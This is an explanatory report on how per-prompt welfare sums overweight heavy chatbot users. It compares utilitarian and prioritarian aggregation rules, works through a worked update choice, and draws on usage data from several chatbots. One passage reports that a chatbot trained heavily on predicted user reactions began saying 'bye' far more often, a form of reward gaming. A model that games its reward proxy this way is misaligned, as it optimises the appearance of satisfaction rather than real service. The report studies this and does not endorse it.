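# How usage frequency distorts welfare sums over individual prompts

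## Prompts, people and the ways of adding them up

Whoever runs an AI system such as a chatbot has to judge whether a change serves its users better or worse. A common method is to score each interaction and add up the scores. But some people use these systems far more than others. If one person sends a hundred prompts in a week and another sends one, the sum contains a hundred terms for the first person and one for the second. This may distort the result or correctly reflect where the system is used most, depending on what the sum should measure.

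A prompt here means one interaction between a user and an AI system, the smallest unit that receives a score. Its per-prompt utility is a positive number measuring how well it served the user, on a scale of 0 to 100 in the examples. A person's usage count, n, is the number of prompts they send in the period. Heavy users send many prompts compared with others on the same system, and light users send few.

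### Where a score comes from

Nobody observes per-prompt utility directly, and the nearest thing is a rating from the user. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* describes using thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT to compare versions of a model in live tests and to supply an extra reward signal in training. But ratings are scarce. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) worked with the heart reactions that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to a response, and only about 0.1% of messages received one. They therefore trained a reward model to predict how people would rate a response, which gave them a score for every response. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the predicted scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts.

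That makes the reward model a good predictor of hearts, which are not quite the same as utility. People tend to give a heart as a conversation closes, and when Han and colleagues trained a chatbot heavily on the predicted hearts, the share of its responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which covers chatbots in production, similarly reports that users often skip the thumbs-up on an early clarifying question and react to the final answer instead, so the question looks worse than it was.

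A score can also come from a third party who judges the outcome. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), about 40 contractors rated the quality of responses from 1 to 7 and ranked alternative responses to the same prompt. Ouyang and colleagues then trained a reward model on the rankings. The contractors had not written most of the prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues concede that a contractor may misread what the user wanted.

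Rewards learned from rankings also have no natural zero. The difference between two rewards gives the log odds that a judge prefers one response to the other, and adding the same constant to every reward leaves those differences unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero by convention, shifting the rewards so that their contractors' own sample answers averaged 0. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for the later stages of training a language model, warns for this reason that such scores don't have a common zero across datasets. A positive utility between 0 and 100 is therefore an idealization, and somebody has to choose its zero and its unit.

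### Why the prompt is the default unit

A log of a chatbot's traffic is a list of interactions, and the usual mathematics also takes interactions as its units. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a reward function maps a prompt and a response to a number and does not take the person who sent the prompt as an input. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model towards responses that a reward model scores highly.) Training then averages over prompts. In the procedure of Ouyang and colleagues, each step presents "a random customer prompt", so people with more prompts in the dataset have their prompts drawn more often. They limited the dataset to 200 prompts per user ID, which restrains the heaviest users, but prompts from someone at the limit are still drawn 200 times as often as those from someone with a single prompt.

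The same thing happens earlier, when people's judgments train the reward model. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) shows that a single reward model trained on pooled comparisons from people who disagree learns a combination of their preferences, in which each user u has a weight η(u). If the comparisons come straight from a log, the obvious value of η(u) is that user's share of the records. *InitGen* (2026), which deals with the suggestions an assistant shows to start a conversation, reports that highly active users contributed more records and stronger click signals. It warns that their feedback can gain disproportionate influence in training.

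Live tests can assign chatbot versions by person but still count results by prompt. Han and colleagues randomly assigned users to versions, then computed each version's rate of hearts as a simple average over a million prompts, treating every prompt as an independent trial. If one person's reactions tend to be alike, the true margin of error is wider than they calculated. This matters most for the smaller of their two reported gains, a 9.7% rise in hearts, because the lower end of its 95% confidence interval is only just above zero.

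Designers can choose whether to weight data by activity or by person. Recommender systems, which rank films or products for each user, have long used both conventions, and *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations* (2025) describes both. A standard training loss called BPR has one term for every combination of a user, an item the user interacted with and an item the user did not. Someone who has interacted with d of the m available items contributes d(m − d) terms, which is nearly proportional to d when d is small compared with m. LightGCN, a recommender, instead samples the same fixed number of combinations for every user. The two approaches can use the same log and differ only in how they sample it.

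### Adding well-being, with and without priority

Utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of people's well-being, w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N for N people. According to *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025), the classical utilitarians took the summing for granted, and the economist John Harsanyi gave compelling arguments for it in 1955. His best-known theorem has two premises. The first is that individual and moral evaluations of risky prospects both obey standard expected utility theory. The second is that a prospect that is at least as good for everyone is at least as good overall, and better overall if it is also better for someone. It follows that moral value is a weighted sum of individual utilities. Since the unit of each person's scale is arbitrary, one can build the weights into the units and keep a plain sum.

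Harsanyi's sum has one term per person. A sum with one term per prompt is equivalent only if the well-being each person gets from the system equals the total utility of their prompts. That may be true, but it does not follow from Harsanyi's theorem.

Prioritarianism gives extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) defines it as ranking outcomes by g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(w_N), where g is a concave transform, a function that always rises but ever more slowly. If a better-off person loses some well-being, a worse-off person gains the same amount, and the gap between them shrinks, the prioritarian sum rises while the utilitarian sum stays the same. Welfare economists have used such functions since the 1970s, as Adler and Norheim recount in *Prioritarianism in Practice*, but the philosophical debate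 took off only with a 1991 lecture by Derek Parfit.

The examples here take g from a family named after the economist Anthony Atkinson, which Nebel (2021), in *Utils and Shmutils*, sets out in full:

g(u) = u^(1−ε) / (1−ε) when ε ≠ 1, and g(u) = ln u when ε = 1.

The parameter ε > 0 is the inequality aversion. The higher it is, the more weight a gain at a low level gets relative to an equal gain at a high level. At ε = 0.5 the formula gives 2√u. The factor of 2 doesn't affect which of two sums is larger, so the examples use √u. With the square root, a 7-point rise from 9 to 16 adds 1, the same as a 19-point rise from 81 to 100.

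Readers can easily overestimate how much priority this gives the worse off. Parfit's lecture used a case from Thomas Nagel, in which a family must choose where to live. The suburb would put a healthy child at well-being 25 and a sick child at 9, and the city would put them at 20 and 10. The suburb has the higher utilitarian total, 34 to 30. Prioritarians often cite the case to show how priority to the worse off could tip the decision towards the city, but the suburb still has the higher total under the square root (8 to about 7.6) and under the logarithm. At ε = 2, the city wins narrowly.

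The Atkinson transform also needs a meaningful zero, which scores learned from rankings lack. Nebel illustrates the problem with two equally miserable people, Ann and Bob, and a choice between giving each of them one extra unit of well-being and giving Bob alone three. If their present level counts as 0, the sum of square roots is higher for helping both, since √1 + √1 = 2 and √3 is about 1.73. If it counts as 100, the sum is higher for helping Bob alone, at about 20.15 compared with 20.10. Nebel rejects the Atkinson family for lifetime well-being, largely because some lives may fall below any sensible zero. A service score that runs from 0 to 100 avoids negative numbers, but the choice of zero can still change which option ranks higher when the two are close.

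### Five sums for one population

In a hypothetical system with eleven users, one heavy user sends 90 prompts, each with utility 64, and ten light users send one prompt each, with utility 16. The heavy user makes up about 9% of the people but sends 90% of the prompts.

Let uᵢⱼ be the utility of person i's j-th prompt, nᵢ the person's usage count, and ūᵢ = (Σⱼ uᵢⱼ)/nᵢ the person's average utility. The table shows five ways of combining these utilities, which cover most of the methods people are likely to propose. The last column gives the value of each for this population, with g as the square root.

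| Rule | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Raw per-prompt sum | Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢⱼ | 5,920 |
| Concave per-prompt sum | Σᵢ Σⱼ g(uᵢⱼ) | 760 |
| Equal-person sum | Σᵢ ūᵢ | 224 |
| Transformed-average sum | Σᵢ g(ūᵢ) | 48 |
| Transformed-total sum | Σᵢ g(Σⱼ uᵢⱼ) | about 115.9 |

The values are on different scales, so comparing one row with another means nothing. Only a change within a row does.

The raw per-prompt sum counts interactions, and a point of utility is worth the same on any prompt, whoever sent it. The concave per-prompt sum also counts interactions, but it gives more weight to a gain on a badly served prompt than to an equal gain on a well served one. This looks like prioritarianism applied to prompts instead of whole lives. Whether priority can sensibly apply to something as brief as a prompt is disputed, and is discussed later.

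The equal-person sum counts each person once and uses the average over their prompts to represent how well the system serves them. Someone who sends 90 prompts has the same weight as someone who sends one. In the transformed-average sum, the number of prompts still doesn't affect a person's weight, but people with low averages get priority.

The transformed-total sum also counts people, but measures each by everything the system did for them in the period. Extra use still raises a person's contribution, though less than proportionally. Oddly, a light user whose only prompt went perfectly ranks as badly off, with a total of 100 against the heavy user's 5,760. Someone who sees the system as a source of benefits may accept that, since the light user did receive little from it, but it probably won't satisfy someone who wants to know whether the system treats people well when they use it.

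The concave per-prompt sum and the transformed-average sum apply the same function at different stages. Adler, in *Social Welfare Functions and Health Policy*, compares the same two orders for policies with uncertain results. Suppose one policy gives one person 25 and another 81, with an even chance of who gets which, while a second policy gives both 50 for certain. Transforming each possible result with a square root before averaging favours the certain policy, about 14.14 to 14. Averaging first gives each person an expected 53 under the uncertain policy, which then scores higher, about 14.56 to 14.14. Chance in this example corresponds to the mix of good and bad prompts within one user's sessions. The parallel is imperfect, because the concave per-prompt sum never divides by the usage count.

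### The choice between two updates

The developers of the eleven-person system have two improvements ready and can ship only one.

- Update A raises every one of the heavy user's prompts from 64 to 81 and leaves the light users at 16.
- Update B raises every light user's prompt from 16 to 64 and leaves the heavy user at 64.

Update A improves 90 prompts by 17 points each, all for the person the system already serves best. Update B improves ten prompts by 48 points each and brings ten people up to the heavy user's current level. Neither update makes anyone worse off, and each person sends the same number of prompts under either update.

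The example also assumes that scores are comparable between people, so that 64 means the same quality of service whoever sent the prompt. Adler shows that sums of this kind, transformed or not, can give different results when scores aren't comparable. This report examines the assumption later, along with the rules that count each person once.

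## Adding raw utilities: each person counts in proportion to use

The total utility of a person's prompts is their usage count times their average. The raw per-prompt sum can therefore also take this form:

Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢⱼ = Σᵢ nᵢūᵢ

The equal-person sum is the same expression without the nᵢ, so nᵢ is the weight on each person's average. In the eleven-person system, the heavy user's average has a weight of 90 and each light user's has a weight of 1. Raising the heavy user's average by one point adds 90 to the sum, as much as raising all ten light users' averages by 9 points each.

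Update A gives the heavy user 17 points, which adds 90 × 17 = 1,530 to the sum. Update B gives each of the ten light users 48 points, which adds 10 × 48 = 480. Update A's total is more than three times as large, although it helps only one person, who is already well served.

This result depends heavily on the usage count. If the heavy user sent 28 prompts instead of 90, Update A would add 476 and lose. A 29th prompt would raise that to 493 and reverse the decision without changing how well the system serves anyone.

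Nobody chose these weights; they come from the log. They aren't necessarily wrong, since heavy users may have more at stake in how well the system works. But that is a reason to give heavy users some extra weight, and it doesn't justify setting the weight at exactly n, as the raw sum does, or counting one person 90 times as much as another.

### The gap between the two averages

Dividing the raw per-prompt sum by the number of prompts gives a per-prompt mean of 5,920/100 = 59.2. Dividing the equal-person sum by the number of people gives a per-person mean of 224/11, or about 20.4. Unlike the sums, these means are on the same scale and can be compared. The system is fairly good by the per-prompt mean but poor by the per-person mean.

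The gap has an exact formula. Let N be the number of people and n̄ the mean usage count. The covariance of two quantities is the mean of their product minus the product of their means, and it is positive when people who are high on one tend to be high on the other. For usage counts and personal averages,

Cov(n, ū) = (1/N) Σᵢ nᵢūᵢ − n̄ × (per-person mean).

The total number of prompts is N × n̄, so dividing the first term on the right by n̄ gives the per-prompt mean. Dividing the whole equation by n̄ gives

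per-prompt mean − per-person mean = Cov(n, ū) / n̄.

In the example, the mean of the products is 5,920/11, or about 538.2. The product of the means is about 9.09 × 20.36 = 185.1. The covariance is the difference, about 353.1. Dividing that by 9.09 gives 38.8, which matches 59.2 − 20.4.

The formula holds for any distribution of usage and utility. The gap is positive when heavy users get better service, as they do here, and negative when they get worse service, perhaps because they bring harder tasks. It is zero when everyone sends the same number of prompts, or when usage and personal averages are uncorrelated.

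A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, so the gap also equals

(correlation of n and ū) × (standard deviation of ū) × (standard deviation of n / n̄).

A large gap therefore requires unequal service, unequal use and a correlation between the two. In the example, the standard deviation of personal averages is 13.8 points, the standard deviation of usage is 2.81 times its mean, and the correlation is 1 because there are only two kinds of user. If the correlation were 0.1 and everything else stayed the same, the gap would be about 4 points instead of 39.

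### Which covariance decides between two updates

The two means can differ and still lead to the same decisions. Whether the decisions differ depends on who gains from each update.

| | Per-prompt mean | Per-person mean | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any update | 59.2 | 20.4 | 38.8 |
| After Update A | 74.5 | 21.9 | 52.6 |
| After Update B | 64 | 64 | 0 |

Suppose usage counts stay the same after an update, which may fail if better service leads people to send more prompts. Let bᵢ be the rise in person i's average. The formula then applies to the rises:

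rise in per-prompt mean − rise in per-person mean = Cov(n, b) / n̄.

The two means rise equally when benefit is uncorrelated with use. If an update gives everyone five more points, both means rise by five and the gap between them stays at 38.8, even though the heavy user is still far better served. Two such updates would rank in the same order, and differ by the same margin, under either mean.

Updates A and B are far from that, since each benefits only one kind of user. A's per-person mean is 42.1 points below B's. The covariance between usage and the difference in benefits shifts the comparison 52.6 points in A's favour, so A's per-prompt mean is 10.5 points above B's. A shift of less than 42.1 points would have narrowed B's lead without reversing it, so benefit and use can be somewhat correlated without changing the ranking.

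Breaking down each update's benefits by how much people use the system would help an operator judge whether per-prompt scoring will distort the next decision. Knowing that heavy users get better service isn't enough to judge this.

### The same choice in biostatistics

The per-prompt mean is the expected score of a prompt drawn at random from the log. Statisticians call this size-biased sampling, because each person's chance of being selected is proportional to their number of prompts. Similarly, a college with one class of 90 students and one of 10 has an average class size of 50, but the average student sits in a class of 82. In the eleven-person system, a random person sends about 9.1 prompts, while the sender of a random prompt sends 81.1 on average. To estimate the per-person mean by sampling, one has to draw a person at random and then draw one of that person's prompts.

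Biostatisticians often have data in clusters, such as the teeth of each patient. If people with bad teeth have lost many of them, an average over all teeth mostly reflects healthy mouths. *Methods for Observed-Cluster Inference When Cluster Size Is Informative* distinguishes an average that weights clusters equally from one that weights members equally. The two generally differ when cluster size is "informative", meaning that the expected outcome for a random member of a cluster depends on the cluster's size. With a chatbot, each person is a cluster and their prompts are its members.

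Hoffman, Sen and Weinberg published an estimator of the equal-cluster average in 2001. It draws one member at random from every cluster, analyses that sample, and averages the results over many draws. In 2003 Williamson, Datta and Satten found that weighting each member by one over the size of its cluster takes less computation and gives equivalent results in large samples. For a chatbot, this means weighting each of a person's prompts by 1/nᵢ, which turns the raw per-prompt sum into the equal-person sum.

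According to *Review of methods for handling confounding by cluster and informative cluster size*, these statisticians compare members that share the same recorded characteristics. This matters for chatbots because heavy users might get better scores only because they bring easier tasks. Usage would then be informative overall but not among prompts for the same kind of task. The two means would still differ overall, but the system wouldn't be serving heavy users better on the same work.

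The choice between updates resembles a problem in medical trials that assign treatments to whole clusters of participants, where a treatment's effect may vary with cluster size. *Informative cluster size in cluster-randomised trials* re-examines one such trial, TRIGGER. For some outcomes, the average effect per participant and the average effect per cluster differed by more than 10%, and the effect per cluster was smaller each time. A small simulation suggested that chance was an unlikely explanation but couldn't rule it out. There is no formal test for informative cluster size, so the paper recommends calculating both averages and comparing them. An operator whose log identifies users could do the same for any update.

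The *CRT-Estimands Framework*, a consensus document on such trials, treats the weighting as part of deciding what to measure. Investigators may give each individual equal weight, or each cluster if they want to know how a treatment affects clusters. The mathematics of these trials applies to chatbots, but the ethical case for weighting members equally does not. In a trial, the members of a cluster are people, so weighting members equally counts every person equally. In a chatbot's log, the members are prompts and each cluster is a person, so the principle that every person counts equally supports weighting clusters equally instead.

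### The effective number of users

One way to measure how concentrated the weights are is to ask how many equally active users would produce the same concentration. The effective number of users is the square of total prompts divided by the sum of squared usage counts:

(Σᵢ nᵢ)² / Σᵢ nᵢ²

If N people all send the same number of prompts, the result is N. If one person sends nearly all of them, it is close to 1. For the eleven-person system, it is 100² / (90² + 10 × 1²) = 10,000 / 8,110, or about 1.23, so the raw per-prompt sum mostly measures how one of the eleven people is doing. Economists apply the same formula to market shares, where it is the inverse of the Herfindahl index of concentration.

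The effective number, Nₑ, also limits how far apart the two means can be. The standard deviation of usage divided by its mean equals √(N/Nₑ − 1). Because a correlation can't exceed 1, the gap between the two means can't exceed this ratio times the standard deviation of the personal averages. When the effective number is half the actual number, the limit is one standard deviation. In the example, the limit is 2.81 standard deviations, and the gap equals that limit.

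For a large system, the effective share (the ratio of the effective number to the actual number) is more useful than the effective number alone. A thousand copies of the eleven-person system would have 11,000 users and an effective number of about 1,233, but the effective share would still be 11%, and Update A would still beat Update B by three to one.

The calculation also depends on the period over which prompts are counted. Someone who sends 90 prompts in one week may send none in the next, and a weekly count would then make use look more concentrated than a yearly count. If the same people are heavy users every week, a longer period won't reduce that concentration.

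### Active days on Bing Copilot

Calculating the effective number for a real system requires every user's usage count, or at least the full distribution of counts. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) had unusually detailed data from Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot, but they classified users by the number of days they were active rather than the number of prompts they sent.

The data came from conversations in the English-language interface between January and September 2024. Anyone who appeared in the first three months was excluded, on the assumption that most of the remaining users were new and could be followed from their first use. Over the next six months, the number of days each person was active followed a power law with an exponential cutoff. Most people were active on few days, and a small share were active on many.

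Hicke and Tomlinson then sampled about 250 users for each number of active days, from one to 50 or more, which gave them 11,905 users and 812,650 conversations. This design is good for comparing heavy and light users, because a simple random sample would contain few very active people. But it can't show what share of use comes from heavy users, because people active on at least 26 days make up half of the 50 groups and are certainly a much smaller part of Copilot's users.

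Counting active days probably understates how unequally people send prompts, because users who were active on more days also had more conversations per day and sent more messages per conversation. Hicke and Tomlinson report these two measures only relative to users active on a single day, so readers can't calculate usage counts from them.

They also had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, judge whether each conversation had completed the user's main task. More active users had higher completion rates. Compared with people active on 10 days or fewer, those active on at least 26 days had a rate 19.3 percentage points higher for summarization and 3.6 points higher for looking up facts. The main exception was website navigation, where their rate was 4.8 points lower. The pattern holds within most types of task, so differences in which tasks people do can't fully explain it.

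If completion measured utility well, this would be evidence of a positive covariance between use and personal averages, so Copilot's per-prompt mean would be higher than its per-person mean. But completion is hard to judge. Hicke and Tomlinson each labelled the same 300 conversations from a public dataset, except for some that weren't in English, and agreed on only 62% of the labels. Their kappa was 0.25, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In just over half of the disagreements, one chose "not completed" and the other "completed". These were mostly conversations with no definite task, such as a user typing "Hi" and the chatbot offering to help.

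The model agreed with one of them on 52% of the labels and with the other on 39%. The sample contained equal numbers of conversations with each of the model's three labels. After adjusting for how rare some labels are, Hicke and Tomlinson estimate agreement of 72% and 81%. They conclude that the model was largely detecting how concrete a task was. More active users may phrase their requests more concretely, in which case the chatbot may not be serving them any better.

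Even a perfect measure of completion would not show who gains from an update. Heavy users could have higher scores when an update mainly helps light users, as Update B does.

### Do people stay heavy or light users?

Hicke and Tomlinson found little sign that people become skilled heavy users through practice. Between the first and last quarters of each person's active days, the complexity of their messages rose by 6–10% and task completion by 0–2%. The differences between heavy and light users were about ten times larger and were there from the start. Copilot's users as a whole changed about three times as much as individuals did, because the people who joined later had different habits.

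This suggests that per-prompt scoring gives extra weight to a distinct group of people, with their own tasks and ways of asking. But Hicke and Tomlinson defined heavy users by their activity over the whole six months, so we can't tell from their comparison how often a light user in one month becomes a heavy user in the next.

OpenAI's data on how much people use ChatGPT shows more change. Six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages per day than at the start and had tried twice as many distinct tasks, according to *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). The two findings are compatible, since people can use a chatbot more without using it very differently. They also concern different products, more than a year apart.

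An average increase of 50% doesn't show whether use has become more or less concentrated. If everyone's count rose by 50%, each person's share of the prompts would stay the same. If most of the increase came from people who were already heavy users, the effective number of users would fall.

### Public logs and power users

Researchers outside the companies often rely on WildChat, a public dataset of conversations with OpenAI's models. People got free access to the models in return for permission to share their data. Hicke and Tomlinson compared WildChat with Copilot and found that WildChat's users resemble Copilot's most active users. Among low-activity users, programming help made up 14.5% of conversations on WildChat and 5.1% on Copilot, while creative writing made up 21.6% on WildChat and 3.5% on Copilot.

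Some of WildChat is hardly conversation. Templates that appear at least 100 times with the same first 500 characters make up 39% of the full dataset. The most common one, for a chat persona in an online game, makes up over 6%. Most of the top ten templates came in bursts after September 2024, a period Hicke and Tomlinson left out of their main comparison.

WildChat also allows an estimate of the top users' share of conversations, but an unreliable one, because it identifies users only by a scrambled internet address. Before their analysis, Hicke and Tomlinson removed 3,099 addresses that had more than 161 conversations or showed signs of being shared between people. These were less than 0.2% of all addresses but accounted for 677,000 conversations, about a fifth of the dataset. Some probably belonged to offices or automated programs, so that fifth isn't the share of the top 0.2% of people.

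Researchers have used WildChat to train models and build benchmarks. A benchmark that takes its prompts from WildChat is also tilted towards power users, even if its designers give every prompt the same weight and never see a usage count.

### How often people say they use chatbots

Surveys can reach people whom logs miss. In February 2026, the Pew Research Center asked US adults how often they use AI chatbots. Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026) gives these results:

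| Frequency | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| Do not use chatbots | 51% |
| Several times a week or less | 25% |
| About once a day | 8% |
| Several times a day | 12% |
| Almost constantly | 4% |

The 51% of US adults who don't use chatbots have no weight in either mean, even when every user counts equally, because they have no prompts to average over. Among users, about half use chatbots daily and about 8% almost constantly.

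Pew measured how often people use AI, not how many prompts they send, so prompts could be much more or less concentrated among frequent users than these answers suggest. Suppose, for illustration, that people in the four groups of users send 3, 7, 30 and 100 prompts a week, from least to most frequent. The "almost constantly" group would then send 45% of all prompts, or 29% if they sent 50 a week instead of 100. This example doesn't account for differences between people within each group.

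Pew Research Center's *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily* (2026) reports daily use by 34% of people aged 30 to 49 and 7% of those aged 65 and over. Unless older users send far more prompts on the days they use a chatbot, a per-prompt sum gives them less weight than counting each person equally would.

### OpenAI's figures on messages and computing power

OpenAI has published several comparisons between power users and typical users. They are easy to mix up because some compare message counts and others compare computing effort.

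OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) reports that workers at the 95th percentile of use send six times as many messages as the median worker. The ratio is 17 for coding messages and 11 for writing and communication. An evaluation that adds up scores for coding prompts alone may therefore give the heaviest users more relative weight than one covering all prompts.

Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, studied 1,764 organizations six months after they adopted ChatGPT Enterprise and found that early-career workers send many more messages than senior ones. In those organizations, a per-prompt sum therefore gives early-career workers more weight.

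OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) measures computing effort in reasoning tokens, the pieces of text a model generates while working towards an answer. Among Plus subscribers, a user at the 95th percentile uses seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median user, and almost three times as many per message. If both figures describe the same people, these users send only a little more than twice as many messages as the typical subscriber. The rest of the difference comes from harder requests. The comparison leaves out many light users on the free plan and the heaviest users on more expensive plans.

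OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) restates this sevenfold figure as seven times more computing power. This is approximate because a model also uses computing power to read a prompt and write the visible answer. Neither version gives a power user's weight in a raw per-prompt sum, because each prompt counts once however long the model spends on it. OpenAI's *How frontier firms are pulling ahead* makes the same distinction for companies. Firms at the 95th percentile use 3.5 times as much "intelligence" per worker as typical firms, but the number of messages accounts for only 36% of their advantage.

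OpenAI also reports that heavier users benefit more. In its enterprise survey, workers who said they saved more than ten hours a week used eight times as many credits, a measure of paid usage, as those who said they saved none. But the workers were estimating their own total time saved, and a person who sends eight times as many messages could save eight times as many hours even if each message were worth the same to everyone. Estimating the covariance between usage and personal averages would require data on the benefit per message.

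### The missing figure

The most useful single number would be the share of all messages sent by the most active 1% or 10% of users, but a search found no such figure for any major chatbot. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) breaks down ChatGPT messages by topic, plan, region and age, but not by how active the sender is.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham et al., 2025) reports that 700 million users sent 18 billion messages a week in July 2025. That is an average of about 26 messages per user a week, but the average doesn't show how unevenly the messages were spread across users. The paper also reports that people under 26 sent nearly half of all adult users' messages, which could mean that young people send more messages each or that there are more of them on ChatGPT.

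The same paper shows that OpenAI can sample messages either way. The company's researchers took one sample of 1.58 million messages from about 130,000 users, with each user represented in proportion to their message volume. They took another with at most six messages from each user. In the eleven-person system, a limit of six would leave the heavy user with 6 of 16 prompts, or 37.5%.

The ratios that OpenAI does publish don't determine how concentrated usage is. Suppose 94 of 100 workers send 10 messages each and the other six send 60 each. The worker at the 95th percentile sends six times as many as the median, just as in OpenAI's enterprise data. The busiest worker sends under 5% of all messages, and the effective number of users is about 55. If one of the six sends 1,000 messages instead of 60, the ratio is still six, but that worker sends 45% of the messages and the effective number of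 users falls to about 5.

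## Why extra weight for badly served prompts does not cancel frequency

Unlike the raw sum, a concave per-prompt sum gives priority to badly served prompts, but heavy users still count for more because they send more prompts. With the square root, Update A raises each of the heavy user's 90 prompts from √64 = 8 to √81 = 9, for a total gain of 90. Update B raises each of the ten light-user prompts from √16 = 4 to √64 = 8, for a total gain of 40. The sum therefore still favors Update A, although Update B's gain per prompt is four times as large.

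The ratio between the two updates' gains has two factors:

A's gain / B's gain = (90/10) × (gain per heavy-user prompt / gain per light-user prompt).

Update A's lead falls from 9 × 17/48, or about 3.19, in the raw sum to 9 × 1/4 = 2.25 with the square root. The square root changes only the second factor and leaves the frequency multiplier at 9.

### Total marginal weight

A person's total marginal weight is the sum of the transform's slope over that person's prompts. It is the rate at which the transformed sum rises when all of those prompts improve by the same small amount. The slope of √u is 1/(2√u), which is 1/16 at a utility of 64 and 1/8 at 16. The heavy user's 90 prompts at 64 give a total marginal weight of 90/16 = 5.625, and each light user's single prompt at 16 gives 0.125. The heavy user outweighs one light user by 45 to 1, compared with 90 to 1 in the raw sum, where every slope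 is 1.

For the Atkinson family the slope is u^(−ε). If all of a person's n prompts have the same utility u, the total marginal weight is

n × u^(−ε).

Uneven quality complicates this, as the next section explains, but doubling a person's prompts doubles their weight at any value of ε. With the square root, being served at quality 16 instead of 64 also doubles the weight, so a second prompt offsets that difference. Even a tenfold difference in quality, between 10 and 100, multiplies the weight per prompt by only about 3.2, so someone who sends four prompts served at 100 outweighs someone who sends one served at 10.

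Curvature reduces the heavy user's weight here only because the heavy user gets better service. If the levels were swapped, with the heavy user at 16 and the light users at 64, the square root would raise the ratio from 90:1 to 180:1. An operator may want this, since the heavy user would then be getting bad service. But the transform does not correct for unequal use in general, because it weights each prompt by how well it is served, regardless of how many others the same person sent.

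Total marginal weight is reliable only for small improvements, because each prompt's weight falls as it improves. Multiplying the starting slopes by the points gained predicts gains of 95.6 for Update A and 60 for Update B, but the true gains are 90 and 40. The error is larger for B because its improvements are larger. When a light user's prompt is close to 64, another point is worth only half as much as the first.

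### The break-even condition

The two updates tie when

heavy-user prompts × gain per heavy-user prompt = light-user prompts × gain per light-user prompt,

with both gains in transformed units. For the eleven-person system this is

90 × [g(81) − g(64)] = 10 × [g(64) − g(16)].

At ε = 1.5 the Atkinson formula gives g(u) = −2/√u. These values are negative, but only the differences matter. A heavy-user prompt gains 2/8 − 2/9 = 1/36, and a light-user prompt gains 2/4 − 2/8 = 1/4. Ninety heavy-user gains total 2.5, as do ten light-user gains, so the updates tie. Update A wins when ε is below 1.5, and Update B wins when it is above.

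That threshold is specific to this usage log. The table shows how many prompts the heavy user would have to send for a tie at other values of ε, if the ten light users still send one each. At ε = 0 the formula reduces to u, which gives the raw sum.

| ε | Gain per light-user prompt ÷ gain per heavy-user prompt | Heavy-user prompts at which the updates tie |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 | 28.2 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 40 |
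| 1 | 5.9 | 58.8 |
| 1.5 | 9 | 90 |
| 2 | 14.3 | 142.9 |
| 3 | 39.9 | 399.2 |
| 4 | 124.3 | 1,243.3 |

If the heavy user sends 900 prompts, Update A wins at ε = 3 and loses at ε = 4. It ties at about ε = 3.72.

The threshold depends on the ratio of heavy users' prompts to light users' prompts. If everyone sent ten times as many prompts, both sides of the condition would grow tenfold and the threshold would stay at 1.5. It changes when heavy users' activity grows faster than light users', or when light users leave.

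Choosing a function outside the Atkinson family doesn't help either. Any function that always rises counts some gain, however small, when the heavy user's prompts go from 64 to 81, and with enough prompts those gains add up to more than ten light users can receive. A function that is flat above 64 would avoid this, but it would also treat every improvement above 64 as worthless for everyone.

### What ε no longer means

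Adler and Norheim count it as a strength of prioritarianism that whoever picks the transform can give the worse off any degree of priority, from nearly none, as in utilitarianism, to nearly absolute. Absolute priority is called leximin, which compares outcomes by their worst-off members and uses the next worst off only to break ties.

Their account assumes one well-being number per person. In a concave sum over prompts, the weight of person 1 relative to person 2, if each gets uniform service, is

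(n₁/n₂) × (u₂/u₁)^ε.

The operator chooses ε, but n₁/n₂ comes from the usage log. The relative weight of two people can therefore change a lot from week to week, even if their quality levels and the operator's view of how much badly served people matter stay the same.

The operator could try to choose an ε high enough to make up for usage. ε would have to be about 3.25 for one light user to weigh as much as the heavy user with 90 prompts, and about 4.91 for a heavy user with 900. If both kinds of heavy user are on the system, no single value works for both.

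A high ε also affects comparisons between people who use the system equally. Suppose two people send one prompt each, one served at 16 and the other at 64. At ε = 3.72, the value that produces a tie in the 900-prompt case, a point at 16 is worth more than 170 times as much as a point at 64. Raising the first person's prompt from 16 to 16.1 would then count for more than raising the second person's from 64 to a perfect 100. Few people who want some priority for badly served users would accept that exchange. The operator would be using ε, which is meant to set how much priority bad service deserves, to settle the separate moral question of how much frequency should count.

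Leximin applied to prompts would select Update B no matter how many prompts the heavy user sent, because the light users' prompts are the worst served. But it would also rank the gain of a tenth of a point in the last example above any improvement, however large, for someone served at 64.

So when usage counts vary, no single ε expresses a fixed degree of concern for badly served people. The concave per-prompt sum still works as intended for someone who thinks priority should go to prompts rather than people, because a single ε can express a fixed degree of concern for badly served prompts.

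### Proportional fairness on a shared link

Engineers who design computer networks have argued over a very similar sum. On the internet, TCP mostly determines how much of a congested link's capacity each data transfer gets. TCP is a protocol that runs on the computers at either end of a connection. It raises the sending rate gradually while the network has room and cuts it sharply when it detects congestion.

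Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998), in *Rate control in communication networks*, analysed generalizations of this kind of scheme for large networks and showed that the rates settle around a proportionally fair optimum. In its simplest form, proportional fairness means choosing the rates that maximize the sum of their logarithms.

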